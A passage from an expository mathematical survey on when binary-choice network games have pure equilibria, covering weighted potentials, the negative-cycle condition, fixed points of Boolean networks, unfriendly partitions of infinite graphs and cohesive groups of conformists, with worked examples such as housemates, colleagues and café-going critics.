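Both parts are necessary. The first follows because multiplying a weight by a positive number can't change its sign. The second follows from multiplying together the equations w_i J_ij = w_j J_ji for all the links in the cycle. Every w appears once on each side and cancels, so the two products are equal.

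The two parts are also sufficient, and the proof shows how to find the numbers. Set w_1 = 1. Whenever player i has a number and a linked player j does not, set w_j = w_i J_ij / J_ji, which is positive because J_ij and J_ji have the same sign. Continue until every player has a number, giving one player the number 1 in each group that has no links to the rest. Two routes to the same player give the same number because together they form a cycle, and the products around it in the two directions are equal.

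It's enough to assign the numbers along one set of routes and then check the links that those routes did not use. If every pair of players is linked, this leaves (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 links to check. With 100 players, that is 4,851 links, compared with about 10^30 strategy profiles.

If the network is a tree, so that it has no cycles of three or more players, matching signs are enough to guarantee a pure equilibrium, whatever the sizes of the weights. For example, a manager and ten employees who interact only with the manager form a tree. As long as each employee agrees with the manager on whether the two of them want to match or differ, there is a pure equilibrium, however unequal their influence.

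When the network has a cycle, the sizes of the weights matter as well as their signs. Suppose each of the three housemates puts a weight of −1 on the one before her and −0.9 on the one after. The signs match in every pair, but the product of the weights around the cycle is −1 in one direction and −0.729 in the other. This game has no pure equilibrium, as shown in the earlier analysis of near-symmetric triangles.

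### An example with unequal weights

Here are the weights for three players without biases. Each row contains the weights that one player puts on the others.

| | On player 1 | On player 2 | On player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Player 3 | −0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The weights are unequal in every pair, so there is no exact potential. The signs match, however, and the product around the cycle is 2 × 2 × (−0.25) = −1 in one direction and 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1 in the other. Starting from w_1 = 1, the link between players 1 and 2 gives w_2 = 2/1 = 2, and the link between players 1 and 3 gives w_3 = −1/−0.25 = 4. The link between players 2 and 3 confirms these numbers, since 2 × 2 = 4 × 1. The potential is

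V = 2 s_1 s_2 − s_1 s_3 + 4 s_2 s_3.

Without biases, four profiles again cover all eight.

| Profile | V | Payoffs | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 5 | 1, 3, 0.75 | nobody |
| −1, +1, +1 | 3 | −1, 1, 1.25 | player 1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −1 | 3, −1, −0.75 | players 2 and 3 |
| +1, −1, +1 | −7 | −3, −3, −1.25 | everyone |

The only pure equilibria are (+1, +1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1). In the third row, player 3 can raise her payoff from −0.75 to 0.75 by moving to +1. This move raises V by 6, four times her gain of 1.5.

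Players 1 and 3 want to differ from each other, but both want to match player 2, so the three can't satisfy every preference. The cycle is negative in both directions. The game still has an equilibrium because it has a potential. A potential requires the sizes of the weights to fit together, but it allows any pattern of signs as long as the two weights between each pair of players have the same sign.

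### Equilibria without a potential

Passing the test is sufficient for a pure equilibrium but not necessary. A game with one-way influence fails the test because one of the two weights is zero and the other is not, but it can still have a pure equilibrium. For example, if player 1 has a bias of 1 and ignores player 2, and player 2 wants to copy player 1 with a weight of 1, then both choosing +1 is an equilibrium. This game has an ordinal potential, V = 2 s_1 + s_1 s_2. Player 1's move to +1 raises V by 2 or 6, depending on player 2's choice, and player 2's switches change V by exactly as much as they change player 2's payoff.

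Other games have a pure equilibrium but no potential of any kind, such as the earlier game with a rebel, a conformist and the conformist's two friends. When one friend is at +1 and the other at −1, their influences on the conformist cancel, so the conformist and the rebel are playing matching pennies. As long as neither friend moves, the conformist and the rebel can cycle through four profitable switches forever. A potential would have to rise at each switch and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

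Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has a function that rises with every profitable switch exactly when it has no loops like this, meaning that no sequence of profitable switches leads back to its starting profile. If there are no loops, one such function scores each profile by the number of other profiles from which players can reach it by profitable switches. When a profitable switch leads from x to y, players can reach y from x and from every profile that leads to x, so y has a higher score. The no-loop condition covers more games than the symmetry test, but checking it generally means examining far more than the weights.

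A potential is also a poor guide to how well the players do. In the stag hunt, they can get stuck hunting rabbits, although V is larger when both hunt deer. Even the profile with the largest V may be bad for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection maximises V, although both would do better by cooperating.

This can happen even in the reduced form of the game, which omits the payoff terms that don't affect incentives. V counts each pair's interaction once, whereas the total payoff counts it twice, because both players receive it. Suppose Ann and Ben still have weights of 2 but stronger biases, 3 for Ann and −3 for Ben. V is largest, at 4, when Ann goes to the party and Ben stays at home, and each then gets 1. If both went, Ann would get 5 and Ben −1, for a total of 4 instead of 2. But Ben would rather stay at home, so both going is not an equilibrium.

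### Infinitely many players

With infinitely many players, V may have no largest value and profitable switches may never run out. An example is an endless line of players who each put a weight of 1 on their immediate neighbours, where the first player has a bias of 2 and everyone else has a bias of 0.5. If the first player starts at +1 and the rest at −1, the second player gains by switching, then the third, and so on without end. An equilibrium still exists, since everyone can choose +1. With negative weights, existence becomes a hard question, which graph theorists have studied for unfriendly partitions.

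The finite result extends to infinite graphs in which every vertex has finitely many neighbours. Pelayo-Gómez (2026) gives a short version of the proof in *Unfriendly partitions of locally finite Borel graphs*. The proof takes any finite set of vertices, adds their neighbours, and chooses the partition of this finite graph with the most links between the two groups. Because all their neighbours are included, each vertex in the original set has at least as many neighbours in the other group as in its own.

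A compactness argument then combines the finite partitions into one partition of the whole graph. Suppose the vertices are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., and for each n there is a partition that satisfies the first n vertices. Infinitely many of these partitions put vertex 1 in the same group. We keep only those. Infinitely many of the remaining ones agree about vertex 2, and so on. These choices form a partition of the whole graph. Whether it satisfies a given vertex depends only on that vertex and its finitely many neighbours. Infinitely many of the original partitions agree with it on all of these, including some that satisfy the given vertex, so the new partition satisfies it too. The same proof works for any biases and symmetric weights if each player interacts with finitely many others.

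This proves that an unfriendly partition exists but doesn't give a usable rule for finding one. Pelayo-Gómez constructed a graph with finitely many neighbours per vertex where no Borel rule, roughly one that can be built up step by step from simple conditions, gives an unfriendly partition. The construction starts with a tree whose vertices are infinite strings of 0s and 1s, where linked strings differ in one digit. Each vertex is then replaced by a group of copies, with group sizes that force linked vertices to make opposite choices in every unfriendly partition. Flipping any one digit must therefore flip the choice. No Borel rule can do this, because Borel rules are measurable. For any measurable rule, the first n digits determine the choice with high probability for some n, so flipping a digit far along the string would rarely change it.

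If a vertex has infinitely many neighbours, its field may be undefined, because a sum of infinitely many +1s and −1s may not have a value. The unfriendly condition therefore compares the number of neighbours in each group, and either number may be infinite. In a countable graph, one whose vertices can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a vertex with infinitely many neighbours is satisfied if infinitely many of them are in the other group. The compactness argument no longer works, because the neighbours in the other group might come later and later in the numbering from one partition to the next. The combined partition might then put all the vertex's neighbours in its own group, even though every partition in the sequence satisfies the vertex.

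Some graphs of this kind are still known to have unfriendly partitions. *Unfriendly partitions of a graph* (Aharoni, Milner and Prikry, 1990) proves that one exists if only finitely many vertices have infinitely many neighbours. *Every rayless graph has an unfriendly partition* (Bruhn, Diestel and colleagues, 2009) says that existence is easy to prove for countable graphs in which only finitely many vertices have finitely many neighbours. It also proves existence for every graph without a ray, which is an endless path that never visits a vertex twice.

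Not every infinite graph has an unfriendly partition, as Saharon Shelah and Eric Milner showed in 1990 by constructing graphs without one. Their graphs are uncountable, and every vertex has infinitely many neighbours. *Unfriendly partitions when avoiding vertices of finite degree* (2023) notes that even under the Continuum Hypothesis (that no infinite size lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers), the smallest known example has ℵ_ω vertices. ℵ_ω is the first infinite size with infinitely many infinite sizes below it.

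The Unfriendly Partition Conjecture is that every countable graph has an unfriendly partition into two groups. It was still open in September 2026, according to Chawda and colleagues. Shelah and Milner proved that the vertices of any graph, countable or not, can be divided into three groups so that each vertex has at least as many neighbours outside its own group as inside it. *All graphs are majority 3-choosable* (2025) extends this result to the case where each vertex has its own list of three permitted groups.

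## Proofs from monotone responses and the signs of cycles

A second family of existence proofs does not require symmetry and depends mainly on the signs of the weights, not their sizes. These proofs cover games such as one where three friends stand in a ring and each wants to copy the one before. The weights in this game fail the test for an exact or weighted potential because every influence runs one way, but all three choosing +1 is an equilibrium, and so is all three choosing −1.

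### When nobody wants to differ

If no weight is negative, a player's field never falls when another player moves from −1 to +1. Best responses are then monotone, so a move up can give other players a reason to move up but never a reason to move down.

Suppose everyone starts at −1 and players switch to +1 one at a time, whenever they gain by it. A player who switches has a positive field, and later switches cannot lower it, so nobody gains by switching back. The process therefore ends after at most N switches. At that point everyone at +1 has a positive field and everyone at −1 has a field of zero or less, so the profile is a pure equilibrium.

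It is also the lowest equilibrium, meaning that anyone who chooses +1 in it chooses +1 in every other equilibrium. Suppose this were false for some equilibrium z, and consider the first player to switch up among those who choose −1 in z. Everyone who was at +1 before that switch also chooses +1 in z, so this player's field in z is at least as high as it was at the switch, and therefore positive. This means −1 can't be the player's best response in z.

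If players start from all +1 and switch down, they reach the highest equilibrium in the same way. If the two processes end at the same profile, the game has no other equilibrium. When Ann and Ben put weights of 2 on each other, neither moves if both start at home or both start at the party, so these profiles are the lowest and highest equilibria. With weights of 0.5, Ann leaves home in the first process and Ben leaves the party in the second, so both processes end with Ann at the party and Ben at home.

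The sign equations have a solution under either tie-breaking rule, because the lowest equilibrium solves them with sign(0) = −1 and the highest solves them with sign(0) = +1.

A game is supermodular if the gain from choosing a higher option never falls when others choose higher options. In the binary-choice game that gain is 2f_i, and Vanelli and colleagues show that the game is supermodular exactly when no weight is negative. The general proof that supermodular games have pure-strategy equilibria uses a theorem from Tarski (1955), *A lattice-theoretical fixpoint theorem and its applications*. Tarski proved that any order-preserving function from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, and that the fixed points also form a complete lattice. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The 2^N profiles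 form one if x counts as below y whenever everyone who chooses +1 in x also does so in y.

Donald Topkis used this approach in 1979 to prove that supermodular games have a largest and a smallest equilibrium. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) explains that one applies the theorem twice, once to each player's largest best response and once to each player's smallest. According to *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games* (2024), Lin Zhou proved in 1994 that the set of equilibria is a complete lattice.

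However, taking each player's higher action from two equilibria doesn't always give a third. For example, in a game with two couples and a neighbour, the members of each couple only want to match each other, and the neighbour goes out (+1) only if both couples do. In one equilibrium only the first couple goes out, and in another only the second does. In the combination, both couples go out and the neighbour stays at home, but the neighbour then wants to join them. The lowest equilibrium above the first two has all five going out.

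### One switch per player

From other starting profiles, some players may want to move up while others want to move down, and if they move in a bad order, they can keep switching forever. Suppose the three friends in the ring start at (+1, −1, −1). Players 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3 can switch in that order, each gaining from the switch, and return to the starting profile. But if player 1 switches first, everyone is at −1, which is an equilibrium.

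Noga Alon proved in 1985 that if no weight is negative, then from any profile some order of moves reaches an equilibrium without anyone switching twice. Researchers studying Boolean networks, whose components are either on or off, later proved a similar result before learning of Alon's, as Richard (2018) recounts in *Positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks*.

The obvious method is to let everyone who wants to move up do so, and then everyone who wants to move down. This reaches an equilibrium, but someone who moved up may have to move back down. Choosing more carefully who moves up avoids this.

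Let x be the starting profile. Call an equilibrium climbable if the players who choose −1 in x and +1 in the equilibrium can switch to +1 one at a time, starting from x, each gaining by the switch. The lowest equilibrium is climbable because players can switch in the same order as they would from all −1, skipping those already at +1, and their fields are at least as high as in that process. Let z be a climbable equilibrium with as many +1s as possible.

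First, the players who need to move up to reach z do so. Then players who gain by moving down do so, until no one else would gain. No one who chooses +1 in z moves down, because all the others who choose +1 in z are still choosing it and so support them. So everyone who moves down is moving for the first time.

We still have to check that no player at −1 now wants to move up. If one did, further moves up would lead to an equilibrium with more +1s than z. That equilibrium would also be climbable, because the same upward moves are still profitable from x without the downward ones. This contradicts the choice of z, so the players have reached an equilibrium.

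Reaching a particular equilibrium can take much longer. In *Asynchronous simulation of Boolean networks by monotone Boolean networks*, Melliti, Regnault and colleagues (2016) construct, for every even N, a monotone network of N components that needs at least 2^(N/2) switches to get from a certain start to a stable state it can reach. For 40 components, that is about a million switches. The components follow more general rules than weighted sums, so the construction doesn't establish that pairwise games can be this slow.

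Players who only need to reach some equilibrium don't need an order of turns tailored to their game. *Fixing monotone Boolean networks asynchronously* (Aracena, Gadouleau and colleagues, 2018) constructs a single list of turns, with length of order N³, that brings every monotone network with N components to a stable state from any starting state. The same list works for every N-player game with no negative weights and a fixed rule for ties, whatever the biases and the sizes of the weights.

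### Renaming the options

Some games with negative weights become games without them if we swap the names of some players' two options. For each player i, let σ_i be −1 if we swap the names and +1 if we don't. The new choices are σ_i s_i, the new biases are σ_i h_i and the new weights are σ_i J_ij σ_j. All payoffs stay the same because σ_i² = 1, so the two games have the same equilibria under different names.

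The weight between two players changes sign when we swap the names of the choices for exactly one of them. In a structurally balanced network, the players split into two camps with no negative weight inside a camp and no positive weight between camps. Swapping the names for everyone in one camp therefore makes every negative weight positive. Vanelli and colleagues prove that this is possible only in structurally balanced networks.

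Every game on such a network has a pure equilibrium, and under the new names it has a lowest and a highest one. If no player's bias is larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of their weights, the game has at least two equilibria. In one, the first camp chooses +1 and the second chooses −1, and in another these choices are reversed. For example, supporters of two rival teams might each choose between two pubs, wanting to drink with their own side and away from the other.

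Structural balance doesn't depend on who influences whom, so it is stricter than necessary. Suppose player 2 copies player 1, while player 3 wants to match player 1 and differ from player 2. No division into camps fits all three links. But player 1 can choose first, then player 2, then player 3, and nobody then has a reason to change.

### Games without a negative cycle

The general result is that **a game has a pure equilibrium if its network has no negative cycle**, where a cycle follows the direction of influence. The proof divides the network into parts, renames the options within each part, and solves the parts in order.

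Two players belong to the same strongly connected component if each influences the other, directly or through other players. Influence between different components can run in only one direction, since otherwise they would be a single component. We can therefore list the components so that each is influenced only by itself and by earlier ones.

Pick any player in a part as the leader, and give every other player the sign of the product of the weights along some route of influence from the leader. Two routes to the same player can't give different signs. If they did, adding the same route back to the leader would produce two closed walks with opposite signs, and the negative one would contain a negative cycle. The signs therefore divide the part into two groups. Since adding a link to a route gives a route to the next player, weights are positive within each group and negative between them.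 So every part is structurally balanced.

We find an equilibrium of the first part by renaming options and letting players switch up from the lowest profile. The choices of players in the first part are then constants in the second, so we add their influence to the biases and solve the second part the same way, and so on down the list. Players in later parts have no influence on earlier ones, so their choices don't affect the equilibria already found. The procedure takes at most N switches.

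Checking for negative cycles is also easy. One assigns signs in each part along one set of routes, then checks whether the remaining weights agree with them. According to Richard's survey, this takes on the order of N² steps.

### Five colleagues

Suppose five colleagues each work at the office (+1) or at home (−1), and their fields are

f_1 = 1 + 2s_2

f_2 = −1 + 3s_1

f_3 = 2s_1 + s_5

f_4 = s_2 − 2s_3

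f_5 = −s_4.

Players 1 and 2 are managers who want to be in the same place. Player 3 wants to be with player 1 and, less strongly, with player 5. Player 4 wants to avoid player 3 and would also like to be with player 2. Player 5 wants to avoid player 4.

The managers influence the other players but aren't influenced by them, so there is no exact or weighted potential. The network isn't structurally balanced either, since player 4 is drawn to player 2 but wants to avoid player 3, who is on the same side as both managers. But the network has only two cycles. One is between the managers, whose weights on each other multiply to 6. The other runs from player 3 to player 4 to player 5 and back to player 3, with weights −2, −1 and 1, which multiply to 2. Both cycles are positive, so a pure equilibrium exists.

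The managers form the first part and have two equilibria, one with both at home and one with both at the office. With both at the office, the remaining fields become f_3 = 2 + s_5, f_4 = 1 − 2s_3 and f_5 = −s_4. Swapping the names of player 4's options removes the negative weights among the last three players. The lowest profile under the new names is (−1, +1, −1) under the old ones.

| Choices of players 3, 4, 5 | Their fields | Who switches |
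|---|---|---|
| −1, +1, −1 | 1, 3, −1 | player 3 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 1, −1, −1 | player 4 |
| +1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, 1 | player 5 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 3, −1, 1 | nobody |

The full equilibrium is (+1, +1, +1, −1, +1). If both managers stay at home instead, the three start at an equilibrium, which gives (−1, −1, −1, +1, −1). These are the only two pure equilibria, and player 4 doesn't get to be with player 2 in either.

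### Random turns

The colleagues would also reach an equilibrium without a plan. Jakubczyk (1989), in *Stochastic Stability of Nonsymmetric Threshold Networks*, proved that if no cycle has a negative product, a network whose units update one at a time settles into a stable state with probability one. Jakubczyk found that such networks have layers, which become stable one after another.

Alon's theorem shows why this happens when turns go to players at random and indifferent players stay put. Applying it to one part after another gives a route from any profile to an equilibrium, with at most one switch per player. If every player is equally likely to get each turn, the next N turns follow this route with probability at least 1/N^N, which is 1/3,125 for five players. The players get such a chance every N turns, so they eventually reach an equilibrium with probability 1.

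As in potential games, the players must move one at a time, because simultaneous moves can go on forever.

### Biases that outweigh all influences

Sometimes a cycle doesn't matter because one of the players on it can't be swayed. If

|h_i| ≥ Σ_j |J_ij|,

then the option that player i's bias favours is a best response whatever the others do. Vanelli and colleagues call such a player stubborn. If everyone is stubborn, there is an equilibrium in which everyone follows their own bias, and it is the only one if all the inequalities are strict.

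When only some players are stubborn, we can set their choices first and ignore all influences on them, which breaks every cycle they belong to. Their choices then shift the biases of the players they influence, which may make some of those players stubborn too. In the directed ring of housemates, one stubborn player is enough to restore an equilibrium.

If no negative cycle remains after these steps, the game has a pure equilibrium. The sizes of the biases and weights matter in one respect, because they determine which influences can ever change a choice.

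### Matching theorems for Boolean networks

Biologists reached similar results by studying genes that switch one another on and off. René Thomas conjectured that such a system needs a positive cycle to have several stable states and a negative cycle to keep oscillating. Mathematicians proved versions of these conjectures for Boolean networks, in which a rule determines each component's next state from the current states of the components. A fixed point is a state that the rules leave unchanged. Once we choose a value for sign(0), the sign equations form a Boolean network, and their solutions are its fixed points.

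| Cycles in the network | Number of fixed points |
|---|---|
| No cycles | exactly one |
| No negative cycle | at least one |
| No positive cycle | at most one |
| Strongly connected, at least one influence, no negative cycle | at least two, which differ in every component |
| Strongly connected, at least one influence, no positive cycle | none |

François Robert proved the result in the first row and showed that parallel updating reaches the fixed point within N rounds. The results in the other rows follow from work by Julio Aracena, as Richard (2015) explains in *Fixed points and connections between positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks* and in the later survey. Richard's *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks* extends the second row to components with more than two levels. So a game in which players choose from a scale, such as how many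 days a week to work at the office, also has a pure equilibrium if it has no negative cycle.

Two of the hypotheses need care when we apply these theorems to games. First, an influence counts only if it changes the component's response in at least one situation. The ring of housemates with one stubborn member looks strongly connected and has only a negative cycle, but it has an equilibrium. The last row doesn't apply to it because nothing can change the stubborn housemate's response. Second, each rule gives a single answer, so the theorems count solutions of the sign equations. A lone player with no bias has no cycles but has two equilibria, and any convention for sign(0) selects one of them.

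For pairwise games without ties, there is a short proof that two equilibria require a positive cycle. Let x and y be two equilibria, and let D be the set of players who choose differently in them. The field of any player i in D has opposite signs in the two equilibria, and only the other players in D can cause the difference. So

x_i [f_i(x) − f_i(y)] = 2 Σ_{j in D} x_i J_ij x_j > 0,

and at least one j in D has x_i J_ij x_j > 0. Going back from i to such a j, from j to another player of the same kind, and so on must eventually lead to a player we have already visited. Multiply the terms around the cycle this creates. Every x appears twice and cancels, so the product of the weights is positive.

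The proof also gives an upper bound on the number of equilibria in other games. Every player on the cycle chooses differently in x and y. So if removing some k players would break every positive cycle, any two equilibria must differ in the choice of at least one of those players. The game therefore has at most 2^k pure equilibria.

A game with no positive cycle has an equilibrium only if some player is stubborn. Suppose there is an equilibrium, and rename the options so that everyone chooses +1 in it. A cycle of only positive weights would be a positive cycle, so there is none, and some player therefore has no positive weights on anyone. For this player, +1 is least attractive when all the others choose +1, yet it is still a best response. It is therefore a best response to anything the others do, so the player is stubborn. This argument allows for ties and doesn't require the network to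 be strongly connected.

We can then set that player's choice and repeat the argument for the rest. Without ties, either we can set every player's choice this way, which gives the only equilibrium, or we reach a point where we can't set any more and the game has no equilibrium. Aracena, Cabrera-Crot and Salinas (2020), in *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network from a positive feedback vertex set*, turned this into a simple test for Boolean networks with no positive cycle. The test starts from any state and updates all the components at once, N + 1 times. If the last update changes nothing, the network has reached its only fixed point, and otherwise it has none. For other networks, they choose k components so that every positive cycle contains at least one of them, and try all 2^k combinations of those components' states.

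Checking for positive cycles is much harder than checking for negative ones. The task is equivalent to finding a directed cycle of even length. Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas solved it with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of N. The algorithm is so elaborate that Richard knew of no implementation in 2018.

At any given state, switching one component changes the responses of only some of the others. Mau-Hsiang Shih and Jian-Lang Dong proved that if these active influences form no cycle at any single state, the network has exactly one fixed point. The condition on negative cycles cannot be weakened in this way, because a network can have no negative cycle of active influences at any single state and still lack a fixed point. Richard's survey describes such networks with six or more components, and a computer search that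 ruled them out for five or fewer. These results concern Boolean rules in general, not only those based on weighted sums.

### Comparison with the potential condition

Neither the potential condition nor the condition on negative cycles implies the other. The one-way ring of three conformists has only a positive cycle, so it satisfies the condition on negative cycles, but it has no potential of any kind because six profitable switches in a row can return the friends to their starting choices. The symmetric triangle of housemates who all want to differ has a potential but contains a negative cycle.

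The cycle test is less sensitive to small changes than a test for a potential. If a network has no negative cycles, we can multiply each weight by a different positive number and change the biases freely, and a pure equilibrium still exists. Such changes usually destroy a potential if the network has cycles of three or more players.

However, few dense networks with both positive and negative weights pass the cycle test. If everyone influences everyone else, the network is strongly connected, so it must be structurally balanced to have no negative cycles. With three players, only 4 of the 64 possible sign patterns are structurally balanced. With ten players, the share is about 4 in 10^25.

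Both tests fail whenever two players put weights of opposite signs on each other, even if the game has an equilibrium, as the earlier game of a rebel, a conformist and the conformist's two friends does. A theorem by Richard covers this game by allowing some negative cycles. It guarantees a fixed point if every negative cycle contains a link from some u to some v whose deletion leaves v in a strongly connected part that contains at least one influence, has only positive cycles and receives no influence from outside. In the example, this link runs from the rebel to the conformist. Deleting it leaves the conformist and the two friends influenced only by one another, with positive weights.

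Here too, an influence counts only if it can change a player's response. If the conformist's weight on the rebel rises from 1 to 2.5, the two friends, with weights of 1 each, can never outweigh the rebel. The network then no longer includes their influence on the conformist, the theorem no longer applies, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

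## Proofs for mixed populations of conformists and nonconformists

A mixed population contains conformists, who want to fit in and have no negative weights, and rebels, or nonconformists, who want to stand out and have no positive weights. When a conformist and a rebel influence each other, their weights have opposite signs, so neither of the general existence proofs applies. The main alternative is to find a group of players who will keep their choices whatever everyone else does, then look for an equilibrium among the rest.

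### Populations of one type

Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, studied networks in which each player has a threshold. A conformist chooses +1 when a large enough share of their neighbours does, and a nonconformist when a small enough share does. They proved that a network almost surely reaches an equilibrium if all its players are conformists or all are nonconformists. The result holds for any network shape, even if thresholds differ between players, and for both one-at-a-time and partly synchronous updates.

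An equilibrium exists when the weights are symmetric. Suppose a conformist has d neighbours and chooses +1 when at least a share τ of them do. The conformist's field is then Σ_j s_j + (1 − 2τ)d, where the sum is over the neighbours. A nonconformist's field is the negative of this. The threshold τ affects only the bias. If everyone is of the same type, the two weights on each link are both 1 or both −1, so the game has a potential.

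The links must run in both directions. The three housemates in the directed ring are all nonconformists, and their game has no pure equilibrium.

Ramazi and colleagues concluded that irregular networks and differences between people are not enough to cause endless switching in such models without another factor, such as imitation or a mixture of conformists and nonconformists. In *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions* (2012), two conformists who meet play a coordination game and two nonconformists play an anti-coordination game. The players in each of these pairs have a common interest, but a conformist and a nonconformist play matching pennies, in which their interests conflict.

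Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026) show in *Network games with heterogeneous players* that varied thresholds don't make the mixed case fundamentally different. They convert any mixture of thresholds into an equivalent game with three types: conformists who follow the majority of their neighbours, rebels who follow the minority, and stubborn players. For example, someone who goes out only if all three of her friends do behaves like someone who follows the majority of five neighbours, two of whom always stay at home.

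### Cohesive groups

The idea of a cohesive group comes from *Contagion* (Morris 2000), which studies when a behaviour can spread from a finite set of people to an infinite population. A group is p-cohesive if every member has at least a proportion p of their neighbours inside it. On an endless line, a block of adjacent players is only ½-cohesive, because the player at each end has one neighbour inside and one outside. Morris also considers regions arranged in a line, where people interact with everyone in their own region and one person in each adjacent region. With three people per region, two adjacent regions form a ¾-cohesive group, since each member has three neighbours inside and one outside.

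Cohesion can stop a behaviour from spreading. Suppose people adopt a behaviour only when at least a third of their neighbours have, and every member of a group has three quarters of their neighbours inside the group. If no one in the group has adopted it yet, no one will, because at most a quarter of their neighbours can have adopted it. Cohesion can also sustain an equilibrium when some of the people outside the group are nonconformists.

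In a game with weights, a group is cohesive if each member has at least half of the total weight of their influences inside the group, ignoring signs. Vanelli and colleagues used a version of this condition that includes biases. Take a group with no negative weights between its members. For each member i, let I_i be the total weight that i puts on other members, and let O_i be the total absolute weight that i puts on outsiders. Let a be one of the two options, +1 or −1. If

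I_i + a h_i ≥ O_i for every member i,

and the outsiders have an equilibrium among themselves when every member's choice is fixed at a, then **the whole game has a pure equilibrium in which every member chooses a**.

To prove this, suppose that all members choose a. Multiplying member i's field by a gives

a f_i = a h_i + I_i + a Σ_j J_ij s_j,

where the sum covers only outsiders. Whatever the outsiders choose, the last term is at least −O_i, so a f_i is at least a h_i + I_i − O_i, which is not negative. Choosing a is therefore a best response for every member. The outsiders can now play their own equilibrium, and nobody in the game has a reason to switch.

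Without biases, the inequality is I_i ≥ O_i, which is the condition for a cohesive group. If the group has only one member, I_i is zero and the inequality means that the member is stubborn. A cohesive group acts like one large stubborn player, except that without biases it can hold either option.

The theorem doesn't limit how strongly the outsiders respond to the group, and the weights between the group and the outsiders can be positive or negative. In the earlier game with a conformist, two friends and a rebel, the conformist puts a total weight of 2 on the friends, so the group of three is secure as long as the conformist's weight on the rebel is at most 2. If that weight is above 2, the game has no equilibrium.

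The condition on the outsiders is also necessary for the argument. If the three housemates in the directed ring ignore a cohesive group elsewhere in the network, the group can settle but the housemates can't. Vanelli and colleagues give two cases where the outsiders always have an equilibrium:

- the weights among the outsiders are symmetric, so their part of the game has a potential;
- the outsiders form a structurally balanced network.

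Fixing the group's choices only changes the outsiders' biases, so these results hold for either option. For the same reason, it is enough for the outsiders' network to have no negative cycle. We can also apply the theorem again to the outsiders by finding a second group among them that is secure once the first group's choices are fixed.

### Four friends and two food critics

Suppose four friends and two food critics each choose between two cafés. Each friend puts a weight of 1 on every other friend and a weight of w on each critic, because the friends admire the critics' taste. The critics are rivals and dislike crowds, so each puts a weight of −r on the other critic and −1 on every friend. Nobody has a bias, and w and r are positive.

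Each friend has an inside weight of 3 and an outside weight of 2w, so the group is cohesive when w is at most 1.5. In that case, because the critics' weights on each other are symmetric, an equilibrium exists in which all the friends go to the same café.

For larger w, let F be the sum of the friends' choices and C the sum of the critics' choices. A friend who chooses s has the field F − s + wC. Choosing +1 is a best response only if F + wC ≥ 1, and choosing −1 is a best response only if F + wC ≤ −1. These conditions can't both hold, so all the friends choose the same café in any equilibrium.

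Suppose the friends all choose +1. Each critic's field is then −4 − r times the other critic's choice, so if r is less than 4, each critic prefers −1 whatever the other does. With both critics at −1, each friend's field is 3 − 2w. This is negative when w exceeds 1.5, so the friends want to switch to −1 as well. The same happens with the cafés reversed, so the equilibrium disappears as soon as the condition fails.

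If r is at least 4, however, the critics' rivalry is strong enough that one goes to each café, and their influences on the friends cancel. When all the friends are at +1, each friend's field is 3, so an equilibrium exists for every value of w.

| | Rivalry r below 4 | Rivalry r of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| w at most 1.5 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| w above 1.5 | no equilibrium | equilibrium |

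The condition is stricter than necessary in the second column because it covers the case where both critics are at the other café, which never happens in equilibrium when the critics are strong rivals.

A bias towards one option makes that option easier to hold and the other harder. For example, if each friend has a bias of 1 towards +1, the group can hold +1 when w is at most 2, but can hold −1 only when w is at most 1.

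### Choosing the group

The secure group doesn't need to include every conformist. If any members of a group fail the inequality for some option, we can remove them and test the rest again. Removing members never raises anyone's inside weight or lowers anyone's outside weight, so a player who fails in a larger group also fails in any smaller group within it. Repeating the removal until no one fails leaves the largest secure group within the original one, though it may be empty.

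The earlier example of five conformists and a rebel shows why smaller groups matter. Arditti and colleagues note that once the first link is deleted, fewer than half of one conformist's neighbours are conformists. In the equilibrium that remains, four conformists choose one option, while the fifth conformist and the rebel choose the other. Those four form a cohesive group, since each of them is playing a best response when every outsider chooses the opposite option. The outsiders are a conformist and a rebel, so their network is neither symmetric nor balanced, but they have an equilibrium when the group's choices are fixed. The theorem therefore covers this game if we choose the four conformists as the cohesive group.

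A group can also be secure when its members don't all choose the same option. If the group is structurally balanced, renaming the options in one of its two camps makes all the weights between members positive. Let τ_i be +1 for members of one camp and −1 for members of the other. The condition becomes

I_i + τ_i h_i ≥ O_i for every member i,

where I_i is now the total absolute weight on other members. If the outsiders have an equilibrium when each member's choice is fixed at τ_i, so does the whole game.

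Vanelli and colleagues give an example with four members and two outsiders. Players 1 and 4 form one camp and players 2 and 3 form the other. The members' inside weights are 4, 3, 4 and 3, and each has an outside weight of 1. The whole network isn't balanced, but the game has an equilibrium in which players 1 and 4 choose +1 and players 2 and 3 choose −1.

The proof works for an even wider class of groups. All it needs is a choice s_i for each member such that

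s_i (h_i + Σ_j J_ij s_j) ≥ O_i,

where the sum covers only members of the group. The weights inside the group can then have any signs. Balance is convenient because it makes every term in the sum positive, but a member can tolerate a few negative terms if the others are large enough.

### Reaching an equilibrium

A cohesive group can sustain an equilibrium, but the players may never reach one. Vanelli and colleagues illustrate this with seven conformists and one rebel. Six of the conformists form two trios, and the members of each trio respond only to one another. The seventh conformist gives a weight of 1 to the rebel and to one member of each trio, and the rebel wants to differ from the seventh conformist.

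The seven conformists form a cohesive group, and the game has two equilibria, in which all the conformists choose one option and the rebel chooses the other. But if one trio starts at +1 and the other at −1, neither trio ever changes. Their influences on the seventh conformist cancel, so that player and the rebel play matching pennies forever.

To rule this out, Vanelli and colleagues introduce a condition called indecomposability. Divide the group into two camps, neither of them empty, with one camp choosing +1 and the other −1. The group is indecomposable if, for every such division, at least one member i satisfies

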